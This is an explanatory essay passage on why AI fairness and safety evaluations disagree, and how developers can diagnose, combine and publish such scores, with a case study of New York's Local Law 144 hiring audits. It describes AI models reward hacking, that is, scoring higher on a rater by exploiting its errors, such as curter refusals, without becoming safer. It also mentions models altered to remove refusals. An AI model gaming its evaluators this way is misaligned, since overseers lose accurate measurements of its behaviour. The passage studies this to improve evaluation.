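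Real tests can be much noisier. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an AI rater that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. In another benchmark from the same group, the measured difference between two conditions varied by a median of 14.4 points across identical reruns, and by 32.7 points at worst.

A few repeats may not be enough. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran a safety test ten times on each model. For models with their safety training intact, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. The 0.9 understates the error in a nine-run average, because the same nine runs are also in the ten-run average. Leaving out one run always shifts the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and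 a ninth of 8.3 is 0.9. A new set of ten runs would typically miss the model's long-run average by nearly 3 points.

Perfectly repeatable scores can still mislead a developer, because rewording an AI rater's instructions can change them. To measure this effect, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having the rater score every response under several wordings, though three wordings give only a rough estimate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between runs is evidence only about that particular combination of prompt and model.

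*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling sessions, reports two kinds of consistency that are easy to confuse. It compared each of three AI raters with itself and each human expert with other experts. The AI raters had reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.94 for a single scoring run, and a single expert had a reliability of 0.20. Because these figures measure different things, they don't show that the AI raters are four times as reliable.

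Researchers also use the laboratory terms loosely. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) defines repeatability as consistency across identical prompts and reproducibility as consistency across reworded ones. GPT-5 scored higher on reproducibility (0.962) than on repeatability (0.932). Under ISO's definitions this should not happen, because letting more conditions vary can't reduce the true spread of results. The reworded prompts guided the model's reasoning, which may have made its answers more consistent than those to the original prompts.

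Repeating the same items also can't show how much a score depends on which items the evaluator happened to write. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A developer can roughly estimate how much the choice of items affects A's score by randomly splitting A's items into halves and comparing the scores.

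### Exchange items and scorers

If the gap survives these checks, the developer can combine each evaluator's items with each evaluator's scorer, meaning the rater together with its instructions and scale. System P answers both sets of items, and both scorers rate all the answers. The scores below are invented:

| System P | A's scorer | C's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A's items | 92 | 78 |
| C's items | 86 | 70 |

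Switching from A's scorer to C's lowers the score by 14 points on A's items and 16 on C's, or 15 on average. Switching from A's items to C's lowers it by 6 points with A's scorer and 8 with C's, or 7 on average. The two averages always add up to the original gap, here 22 points, so scoring accounts for about two thirds of the gap and items for the rest.

This division is useful only when the two effects are roughly independent. Suppose the exchange had instead given:

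| System P | A's scorer | C's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A's items | 92 | 90 |
| C's items | 90 | 70 |

On average, scoring and items now account for 11 points each, but changing only one of them lowers the score by just 2 points. The score is low only when C's items and C's scorer are used together. This interaction could arise if only C's items prompt the system to give some groups less useful help, and only C's scorer penalizes it for doing so. Such a pattern suggests that the evaluators define fairness differently, so the developer should read the answers to C's items that the two scorers rate most differently.

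Sometimes the exchange is impossible. For example, a scorer that compares answers to paired prompts can't rate unpaired conversations. The developer then can't separate the two effects, but does learn that the evaluators built their tests around different kinds of evidence.

#### Why one system isn't enough

The exchange with system P explains a difference in level. To explain why A ranks P above Q while C ranks Q above P, the developer has to repeat it with Q. This table gives P's score minus Q's:

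| P minus Q | A's scorer | C's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A's items | +4 | +2 |
| C's items | −12 | −15 |

Changing the scorer moves the difference by 2 or 3 points, while changing the items moves it by 16 or 17. The items therefore cause almost all of the reversal, even though scoring caused most of the gap for P alone. C's scorer is stricter than A's, but by about the same amount for both systems. A developer who had tested only P would have tried to fix the scoring instead of the items.

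Two systems can explain one reversal, but it takes many more to learn whether C's items generally favour a certain kind of system.

#### Five benchmarks, fully exchanged

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran a much larger exchange in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They used five benchmarks for harmful requests, all with categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies, and had 13 open models each answer every prompt once. They then had each benchmark's scorer rate all the responses, including those to the other four benchmarks' prompts.

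The clearest case was ForbiddenQuestions, whose own scorer rated 97% of the responses to its prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% unsafe. Its scorer was counting almost any answer as a failure, so someone who saw only the published score might wrongly think the prompts were unusually provocative.

Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099. But this was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The rankings were stable only at the top and bottom. One model adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions depending on the combination of prompts and scorer.

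Agreement also varied by type of harm. Rankings from different benchmarks correlated at 0.84 on average for fraud but at only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, privacy rankings correlated with those for other harms at 0.69, so the choice of benchmark affected privacy rankings more than the type of harm supposedly being measured did. A developer should do the exchange separately for each part of an attribute if there are enough items.

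A large scoring effect doesn't show which part of the scorer causes it. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording an AI rater's instructions produces about as much variance as replacing the rater with another model. To separate these effects, a developer can change the instructions while keeping the model, then change the model while keeping the instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends recalibrating or removing a rater that is consistently harsher than the others, but reviewing the individual items when raters disagree only about those.

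Tests in which an AI model plays the user have a third part to exchange, the model itself, which Gautam and colleagues call the auditor. They argue that differences between scorers largely cancel when comparing systems, as in the example of P and Q, but that differences between auditors don't. Their strongest auditor made even the safer models fail, which nearly erased the differences between models. Two evaluators who use the same scenarios and scorer could still disagree because one has a more persistent auditor.

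### Test reference systems

The exchange can locate a disagreement, but it can't show whether either test detects fairness. Laboratories can check a method against a material with an accepted value. No chatbot has an accepted fairness score, but a developer can build two versions of a system, one of which should be fairer than the other, and see whether each test detects the difference.

Gautam and colleagues did this for safety by comparing ordinary models of three sizes with "abliterated" versions, which had been altered internally to remove their tendency to refuse requests. For each size, they ran the test ten times on each version. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model would score higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one (0.5 would be chance). With their main scorer and auditor, the probability was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three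 sizes.

A test that fails such an easy comparison is of little use, but one that passes could still miss the smaller differences between two commercial products, because removing refusals is a drastic change. A developer could make the check harder with a graded series, such as systems that give one group worse help in 5%, 10% and 20% of conversations. The comparison also involves only refusals, so a test that just counted refusals would pass. Gautam and colleagues accept that passing is necessary but not sufficient, and they suggest trying the procedure on deliberately bad tests to see whether it rejects them. Their results with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, give some sign that it can reject tests, since some of Petri's 38 default scores passed and others failed.

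The deeper weakness is that whoever builds the reference systems has to decide what counts as high or low. A defines an unfair system as one that changes its answer according to who is asking. C's definition also includes a system that gives everyone the same job-hunting advice when that advice is useless to people who can't drive, yet this system would get a perfect score on A's test.

The best response is probably for each evaluator to build a pair and run both tests on both pairs. If a test can't separate the pair its own evaluator built, it is faulty by that evaluator's standard. If each test separates only its own evaluator's pair, the evaluators are measuring different things. If both tests separate both pairs, they have something in common, and the developer should check whether the disagreement comes from differences in strictness or in the choice of items.

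Other people may also reject the builder's idea of a good example. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, includes reference answers written by experts. These should have met nearly all of its criteria, but human raters passed them on only 80.9% of them. Either the answers were worse than the experts thought or the raters understood the criteria differently, and in both cases the reference answers were an unreliable standard.

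### Look for an outside criterion

Reference systems are artificial, so the developer can finally check whether the scores predict something that matters outside the tests. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which people can observe directly, from an abstract construct such as trustworthiness. For a fairness test, possible criteria are expert judgements of real conversations, users' willingness to delegate decisions, and recorded harm. If only A's score predicts the chosen criterion, the developer has a reason to prefer A for that purpose. If A's score predicts one criterion and C's predicts another, both tests may be working.

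Each of these criteria can be disputed. Experts often disagree, as they did in the counselling study. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.20, so even a perfect test could correlate with them at only about √0.20, or 0.45. The panel's average had a reliability of about 0.79, which raises the maximum correlation to 0.89, but an average can hide a real split between two schools of thought.

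People may delegate triage decisions to a system because it shares their prejudices, so a test that predicts their trust doesn't necessarily measure fairness. Recorded harm is closest to what most people care about, but it is rare, arrives late and depends on who complains. If members of one group seldom report bad treatment, a system that treats them badly will look fair in the records, much as arrest data can misrepresent crime.

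Using more than one criterion makes a developer less dependent on any single one. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA program combines expert annotation with feedback from the people who tried the systems. When experts and users disagree, someone still has to decide whose judgement counts.

### What official guidance asks for

Much of this procedure depends on records that evaluators have to keep from the start. In guidance published in 2026, the International Network recommends repeated trials, full logs of both the model's answers and the AI rater's verdicts, and tests made of interchangeable parts. An evaluator who follows this advice can hand over the transcripts and working scorer that an exchange requires. The network also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be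 reproducible.

But the network's advice mainly covers capability tests. It excludes the interpretation of results and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. Tests of fairness or maximization are usually propensity evaluations.

NIST has moved in the same direction. In January 2026, it invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents draft practices meant to support validity, transparency and reproducibility. A month later, its report on statistical models showed how to separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions, which is close to what laboratories call estimating repeatability. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes an international standard on AI testing that would define validity and reliability, and possibly measurement error. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for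 Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also from NIST, presents a draft method for tailoring assessments to an organization's needs. Tailoring makes a test more relevant to the organization but probably makes its scores harder to compare with those of others.

These publications help more with repeatability than with reproducibility between evaluators. For reproducibility, the network's joint exercises are the closest equivalent to an interlaboratory comparison. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a newer program that runs models on hidden test data, starting with models that handle images and text. The program resembles the proficiency tests used to check laboratories, but it tests models instead of evaluators. An organizer could test evaluators by sending several of them the same system with a hidden alteration and seeing which ones detect it.

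### Cost and access

| Check | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| definitions and settings | documents, items and logs | reading |
| repeats | the complete test and the system | one full run per repeat |
| exchange of scorers | transcripts and scoring instructions | scoring only |
| exchange of items | items and the system | new answers, then scoring |
| reference systems | a model the developer can prompt or alter | building the versions, then repeated runs |
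| outside criterion | experts, users or incident records | people's time, often over months |

Exchanging scorers would use less than a fifth of the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) of a new run, because the scorers can rescore old transcripts. This estimate is based on Gautam and colleagues' main set-up, where the scorer used about 18% of the tokens, the system under test 48% and the auditor 34%. Adding raters can also help, even if it means using fewer items. *Hidden Measurement Error* compares 360 possible designs for a safety benchmark and finds that using fewer items and more varied raters could cut the error by 9% for the same money.

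The harder problem is often getting access to the test items and the model. Evaluators may keep their items secret so that developers can't train on them, and companies may not let outsiders alter a model. If the items are secret, each evaluator can run the other's scorer privately and release only the scores for each item.

A small developer can investigate a disagreement with data that others have released. With *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai and colleagues published the item-level outputs and scores of all the models they tested. The developer can take two bias benchmarks from this data, apply one new scorer to both sets of transcripts where the formats allow, and check whether the two model rankings become more alike. This requires paying only for the scoring, and it covers far more systems than a small company could afford to run. The developer can then run its own system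 on the same items and see where it ranks.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that standardized releases of item-level data should be mandatory. If a release includes scores for each item, a developer can see which items separate two systems, but rescoring requires transcripts, and measuring the noise requires repeated answers to the same item.

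## What should a developer do with scores that conflict?

How a developer should report conflicting fairness scores depends largely on why they differ. If the evaluators use the same definition and their scores differ only because of noise, the average is a better estimate than any single score. With independent errors of equal size, averaging three evaluators' scores reduces the typical error to about 58% (1/√3) of one evaluator's. If one evaluator has made an identifiable mistake, such as setting the answer length limit too low, the developer should ask for a rerun, because averaging would dilute the mistake without removing it.

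Averaging the scores makes little sense when the definitions differ. If A gives system P 92 for identical answers and C gives it 70 for equally useful help, the average of 81 measures neither. The developer should report both scores and label each with what it measures.

In many cases, some evaluators share a definition and others don't. The developer can then average scores within a definition but not across definitions. If A and B share a definition of fairness and C uses a different one, P scores 93.5 on the first and 70 on the second, while Q scores 92.5 and 85. A buyer can see that Q is one point lower than P on the first definition and 15 points higher on the second.

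### How the rule changes the choice

A developer who has to pick one system still needs a rule for combining the scores. The table shows several rules applied to the five invented systems.

| System | Mean | Lowest score | Evaluators giving 80 or more | Evaluators giving 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85.7 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 90.0 | 85 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 79.0 | 62 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 84.7 | 80 | 3 | 1 |
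| T | 79.7 | 74 | 1 | 0 |

Q has both the highest mean and the highest minimum. But if the developer wants at least 90 from a majority of evaluators, only P qualifies. If Q is too expensive, P has the highest mean of the rest and S has the highest minimum. If the developer requires at least 80 from every evaluator, only Q and S qualify, and the developer can choose between them on price.

Averaging the scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is reasonable when the scores estimate the same thing, but not when a low score means that one group gets useless medical advice. A worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, suits harms that nothing else can offset better. But it is more sensitive to noise. The lowest of three equally accurate scores with a standard deviation of 3 will on average be 2.5 points too low.

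Strict evaluators also have more influence under a worst-case rule. C, for example, gives the lowest score to three of the five systems. A developer can correct for this by expressing each score as the number of standard deviations above or below that evaluator's average. P and S then have the same worst score, −0.61, so S no longer has a clear advantage. But the adjusted scores depend on which other systems the evaluators tested, so they can't be used for a pass mark.

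A threshold is easy to explain and enforce, but it treats scores of 80 and 97 alike, and a small error near the threshold can change the result. S gets exactly 80 from A, so it could easily fail on a rerun.

### Training on one evaluator's score

Training on a score changes the system, while reporting the score does not. Any score reflects both the attribute and the evaluator's errors, and training will raise it through whichever is easier to change. For example, OpenAI's AI rater often missed polite refusals, so a model trained on its scores could learn to refuse more curtly and score higher without becoming any safer.

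AI researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. They have studied it mostly with reward models, models trained on human preferences to score another model's answers. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues used one large reward model as a "gold" standard, trained smaller ones on its output, and then optimized answers to score well on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell.

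#### Several reward models for one goal

An obvious defence is to train on the combined score of an ensemble of reward models. Developers can use the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Thomas Coste and colleagues tried such rules in a set-up like Gao's. When the system picked the best of many answers, the two cautious rules (the lowest score and the penalized mean) nearly eliminated over-optimization and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

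*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the reward models differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. In the other, they had different seeds from the start of pretraining. Both beat a single reward model, and the second generalized better. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble.

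*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates errors specific to one rater, which averaging cancels, from errors that all raters share. Some shared errors are harmless in training because they don't change which answer wins, as when every rater deducts ten points from all answers to a question. The dangerous ones vary with the answer, such as a shared preference for confident language. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a biased average grows, the trained model converges on what that average rewards.

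A simplified calculation shows how much an ensemble can help. Suppose a developer has many versions of a system whose true fairness varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each evaluator's score adds a shared error (3 points) and an error of its own (4 points). If all of these are independent and follow normal curves, and the developer picks a version that scores 10 points above average, the expected real gain is

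10 × 5² / (5² + 3² + 4²/k),

where k is the number of evaluators averaged.

| Evaluators averaged | Expected real gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 6.6 |
| unlimited | 7.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few evaluators, and adding more never gets the result past 7.4. Training can do much worse because it searches for large errors instead of encountering them by chance. Gao's experiments show that the real gain can become a loss.

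A penalty for disagreement doesn't correct errors that evaluators share. If an answer deserves 60 and three evaluators give it 75, 80 and 85, their scores differ from each other by at most 10 points but are on average 20 points too high. The evaluators' average squared error (417) is the squared error of their mean (400) plus the variance of their scores (17), so measuring disagreement misses nearly all of the error.

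Ensembles also cost more to train and run than single models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper versions, in which several scoring heads share most of one model or researchers average the parameters of several models. Sharing more of the model saves money but probably leads the scorers to make more of the same errors, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues' results favour ensembles with fewer shared errors.

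These experiments involve reward models built for the same goal, so they don't justify training on the average of A's and C's scores when the two evaluators define fairness differently. Their disagreement comes from those definitions, not from error that averaging should remove. A model could gain 20 points on A's test and lose 15 on C's, and its average would still rise. The developer would do better to set a minimum for each score, then try to raise one without lowering the other.

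#### Keeping one test out of training

A developer can also keep one evaluator's test out of training and use it only as a check. Eisenstein and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. They found that aligning a model to one reward model did not always improve its score from another reward model trained on the same data. A developer who looked only at the first score would have missed this.

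In the calculation above, training on three evaluators instead of four lowers the expected real gain only slightly, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. The developer can then use the fourth evaluator for a score that training hasn't directly optimized.

The held-out test has to use the same definition of fairness as the training tests, with new items and preferably a different kind of rater. If the definition differs, a falling score might mean only that the developer has improved one kind of fairness at the expense of another. If the AI rater is the same, it will probably reward the same tricks. Even a good held-out test can't reveal an error that every available evaluator makes, so someone should also read a sample of the trained system's answers.

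A held-out test gradually becomes another training target if the developer keeps using it. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally fair versions on the held-out items and releases the one with the best score. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will on average score 5.6 points above its true level. The developer should use the held-out test rarely and have the test's evaluator write new items before the final check.

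### Choosing and publishing a definition

When A and C both measure legitimate meanings of fairness, someone has to decide which one matters for the product. Developers know the system best and can act quickly, but each has an incentive to prefer the definition its own system already meets. The people affected know which errors hurt them, but they may disagree among themselves, and a majority vote can overlook a small group that suffers most of the harm. A regulator can bind all competitors at once, but it works slowly and faces lobbying.

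New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, is an example of a regulator's choice. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), records two drafts, each followed by public comments and a hearing. Commenters included employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy organizations. After the first round, the department narrowed the definition of the tools the law covers. After the second, it allowed auditors to leave out very small groups.

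The procedure was open but not neutral. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that industry lobbying influenced which tools the law covers and its lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age. Advocacy groups spoke for job applicants, but the applicants had no vote on the definition.

A developer can sensibly treat any legal definition as a minimum and ask the people affected by the errors which other definitions matter. For a hiring tool, that means consulting applicants as well as the employers who pay for it. The developer can then choose among the remaining definitions, and should explain the choice.

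Whether the evaluator is chosen before or after the scores are seen matters as much as who chooses it. If each of the five invented vendors sees all its scores and advertises the highest, all five will quote B, and buyers will see scores from 88 to 97 but not C's much lower scores for P and R. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and no evaluator has to be lenient. With ten equally accurate evaluators whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 7.7 points too high.

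To prevent this, a developer can publish a dated plan before anyone runs the tests. It should state

- the definition, in a sentence or two, and who chose it
- the evaluators, the versions of their tests and the settings
- the rule for combining scores, and any pass mark
- which scores the developer will publish if they conflict (preferably all of them).

If the test items have to stay secret, the evaluator can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file of items, so that anyone with the file can later confirm that it hasn't changed. The developer can still revise the plan for a good reason, as long as the original plan and its results stay public. A plan is weaker evidence when the developer could have run the tests privately before publishing it. To address this, the evaluator can write new items after the plan is published.

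### One standard test or several

Some of these problems would disappear if everyone used the same test. Buyers could compare systems directly, each developer would pay for one evaluation instead of five, and nobody could choose a definition because it produced a better score. The case for several tests is that one test covers only part of a contested attribute and gives developers a single target to train towards. It also imposes one definition of fairness when people have good reasons to disagree about what fairness means. Berg and colleagues made a similar objection to standardizing sustainability ratings.

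New York's law allows a test of both positions, because it has one formula but many auditors. Since July 2023, employers may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

For tools that give applicants a score, the selection rate becomes the share of the group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate this rate by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The ratio of the groups' rates is a version of demographic parity, so it doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio, but many readers apply the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

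#### Did one formula make the audits comparable?

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The group with the highest selection rate should have a ratio of 1, so no ratio should be higher. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors had different interpretations of which groups could serve as the comparator.

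The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.70 when the auditor follows the formula and compares it with the first group, but 0.84 when the auditor compares every group with the second.

Even the department's worked example is inconsistent. One table has 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. Another splits Hispanic applicants by sex, and its figures add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections. Thirteen applicants of unknown sex could explain the difference in applicants, but they can't account for 32 more selections. Using the second table's totals, the ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

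The data varied more than the arithmetic. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some of this test data was randomly generated scores. Auditors may also pool records from several employers. Suppose one employer selects 50% of both its male and female applicants, while another selects 50% of men and 30% of women. The second employer's ratio is 0.6, but if both have equal numbers of applicants, the pooled ratio is 0.8. The second employer could publish the pooled ratio and appear to meet the four-fifths rule.

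Missing information about applicants adds further uncertainty. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). In the department's example, women have a ratio of 0.979, but 250 applicants are missing data on sex or race. If all 250 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. Gerchick and colleagues applied such limits to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case, and 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

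The impression ratios give also depends on how readers summarize them. *Null Compliance* (2024) covers 13 early audit reports, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their larger sample. These results are compatible because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being low, 61% of audits would have at least one low ratio.

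#### Cost, coverage and gaming

The law did save some employers money, because several can share one audit of the same tool. It did less to limit the choice of evaluator. Employers and vendors can't change the formula, but they can choose the auditor and, to some extent, the data. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample declared whether tools had "passed", and they found no published audit in which this auditor had failed one. This is what we would expect if companies shopped for favourable opinions, but it doesn't prove bias, since a company may decide not to use a tool that fails. Auditors aren't allowed to have a financial interest in the companies involved, but that rule doesn't stop a dissatisfied client from hiring a different auditor the next year.

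The audits measure disparities by sex and race only, so a tool that rejects disabled applicants could still get perfect ratios. Auditors may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that some groups make up less than 2% of the city's whole population. In the department's example, the only ratio under 0.8 in the combined table is 0.789, for Native American women, who are fewer than 1% of the applicants. An auditor could leave that ratio out, though the summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate and explain the exclusion. The exemption has a statistical reason, which is that one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

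Developers can also game a fixed formula. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. Fifty from each group score above the median, but 15 from the first group and 5 from the second score in the top tenth. The official ratio, which compares the shares above the median, is a perfect 1. But employers seldom interview everyone above the median, and one that interviews only the top tenth would select the second group at a third of the first group's rate. A vendor could produce this result by adjusting scores only around the median. Gerchick and colleagues don't report that any vendor did so, but they recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

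#### The law at the end of 2026

A standard also needs someone to check that people follow it. Between July 2023 and June 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found little wrong, whereas the Comptroller found 17 potential violations at the same companies. So two public bodies applied the same law to the same companies and disagreed. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement.)

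The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond complaints. That may be changing, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a department with a new commissioner, more staff and a more aggressive approach, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The article's main examples concern prices and subscriptions, so it's too early to conclude that hiring audits will get better.

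The federal standards behind the city's formula are in doubt. The city based its ratio on Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines and took its list of racial groups from an EEOC reporting form. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on the law, concluded that those guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. A month later, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form. The law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review.

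None of this repeals the city's law, whose formula is written into its own rules. But the city may need a new list of groups, and the federal government now rejects the idea of fairness on which the ratio is based. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that other states have made different choices. Illinois has prohibited AI with discriminatory effects since January 2026. Connecticut will require employers to disclose their use of AI tools from October 2027. It won't require bias audits, but its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing.

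New York's experience is better evidence against loosely specified standards than against standards in general. Rules could specify the comparator, how to treat missing data and when to use pooled records. A public register of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would make unfavourable audits harder to hide, and assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Even if every auditor calculated the ratio the same way, it would leave out disability and the quality of hiring decisions, so there is still a case for additional tests.

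A developer of a hiring tool can combine the two approaches without waiting for the law to improve. It can publish the standard ratio exactly as the rule defines it, with limits for missing data, alongside the ratio at the cut-off each employer uses. It can then report tests for other groups and other definitions of fairness under their own names. If the developer trains the tool to improve the standard ratio, it should keep at least one of those other tests out of training.
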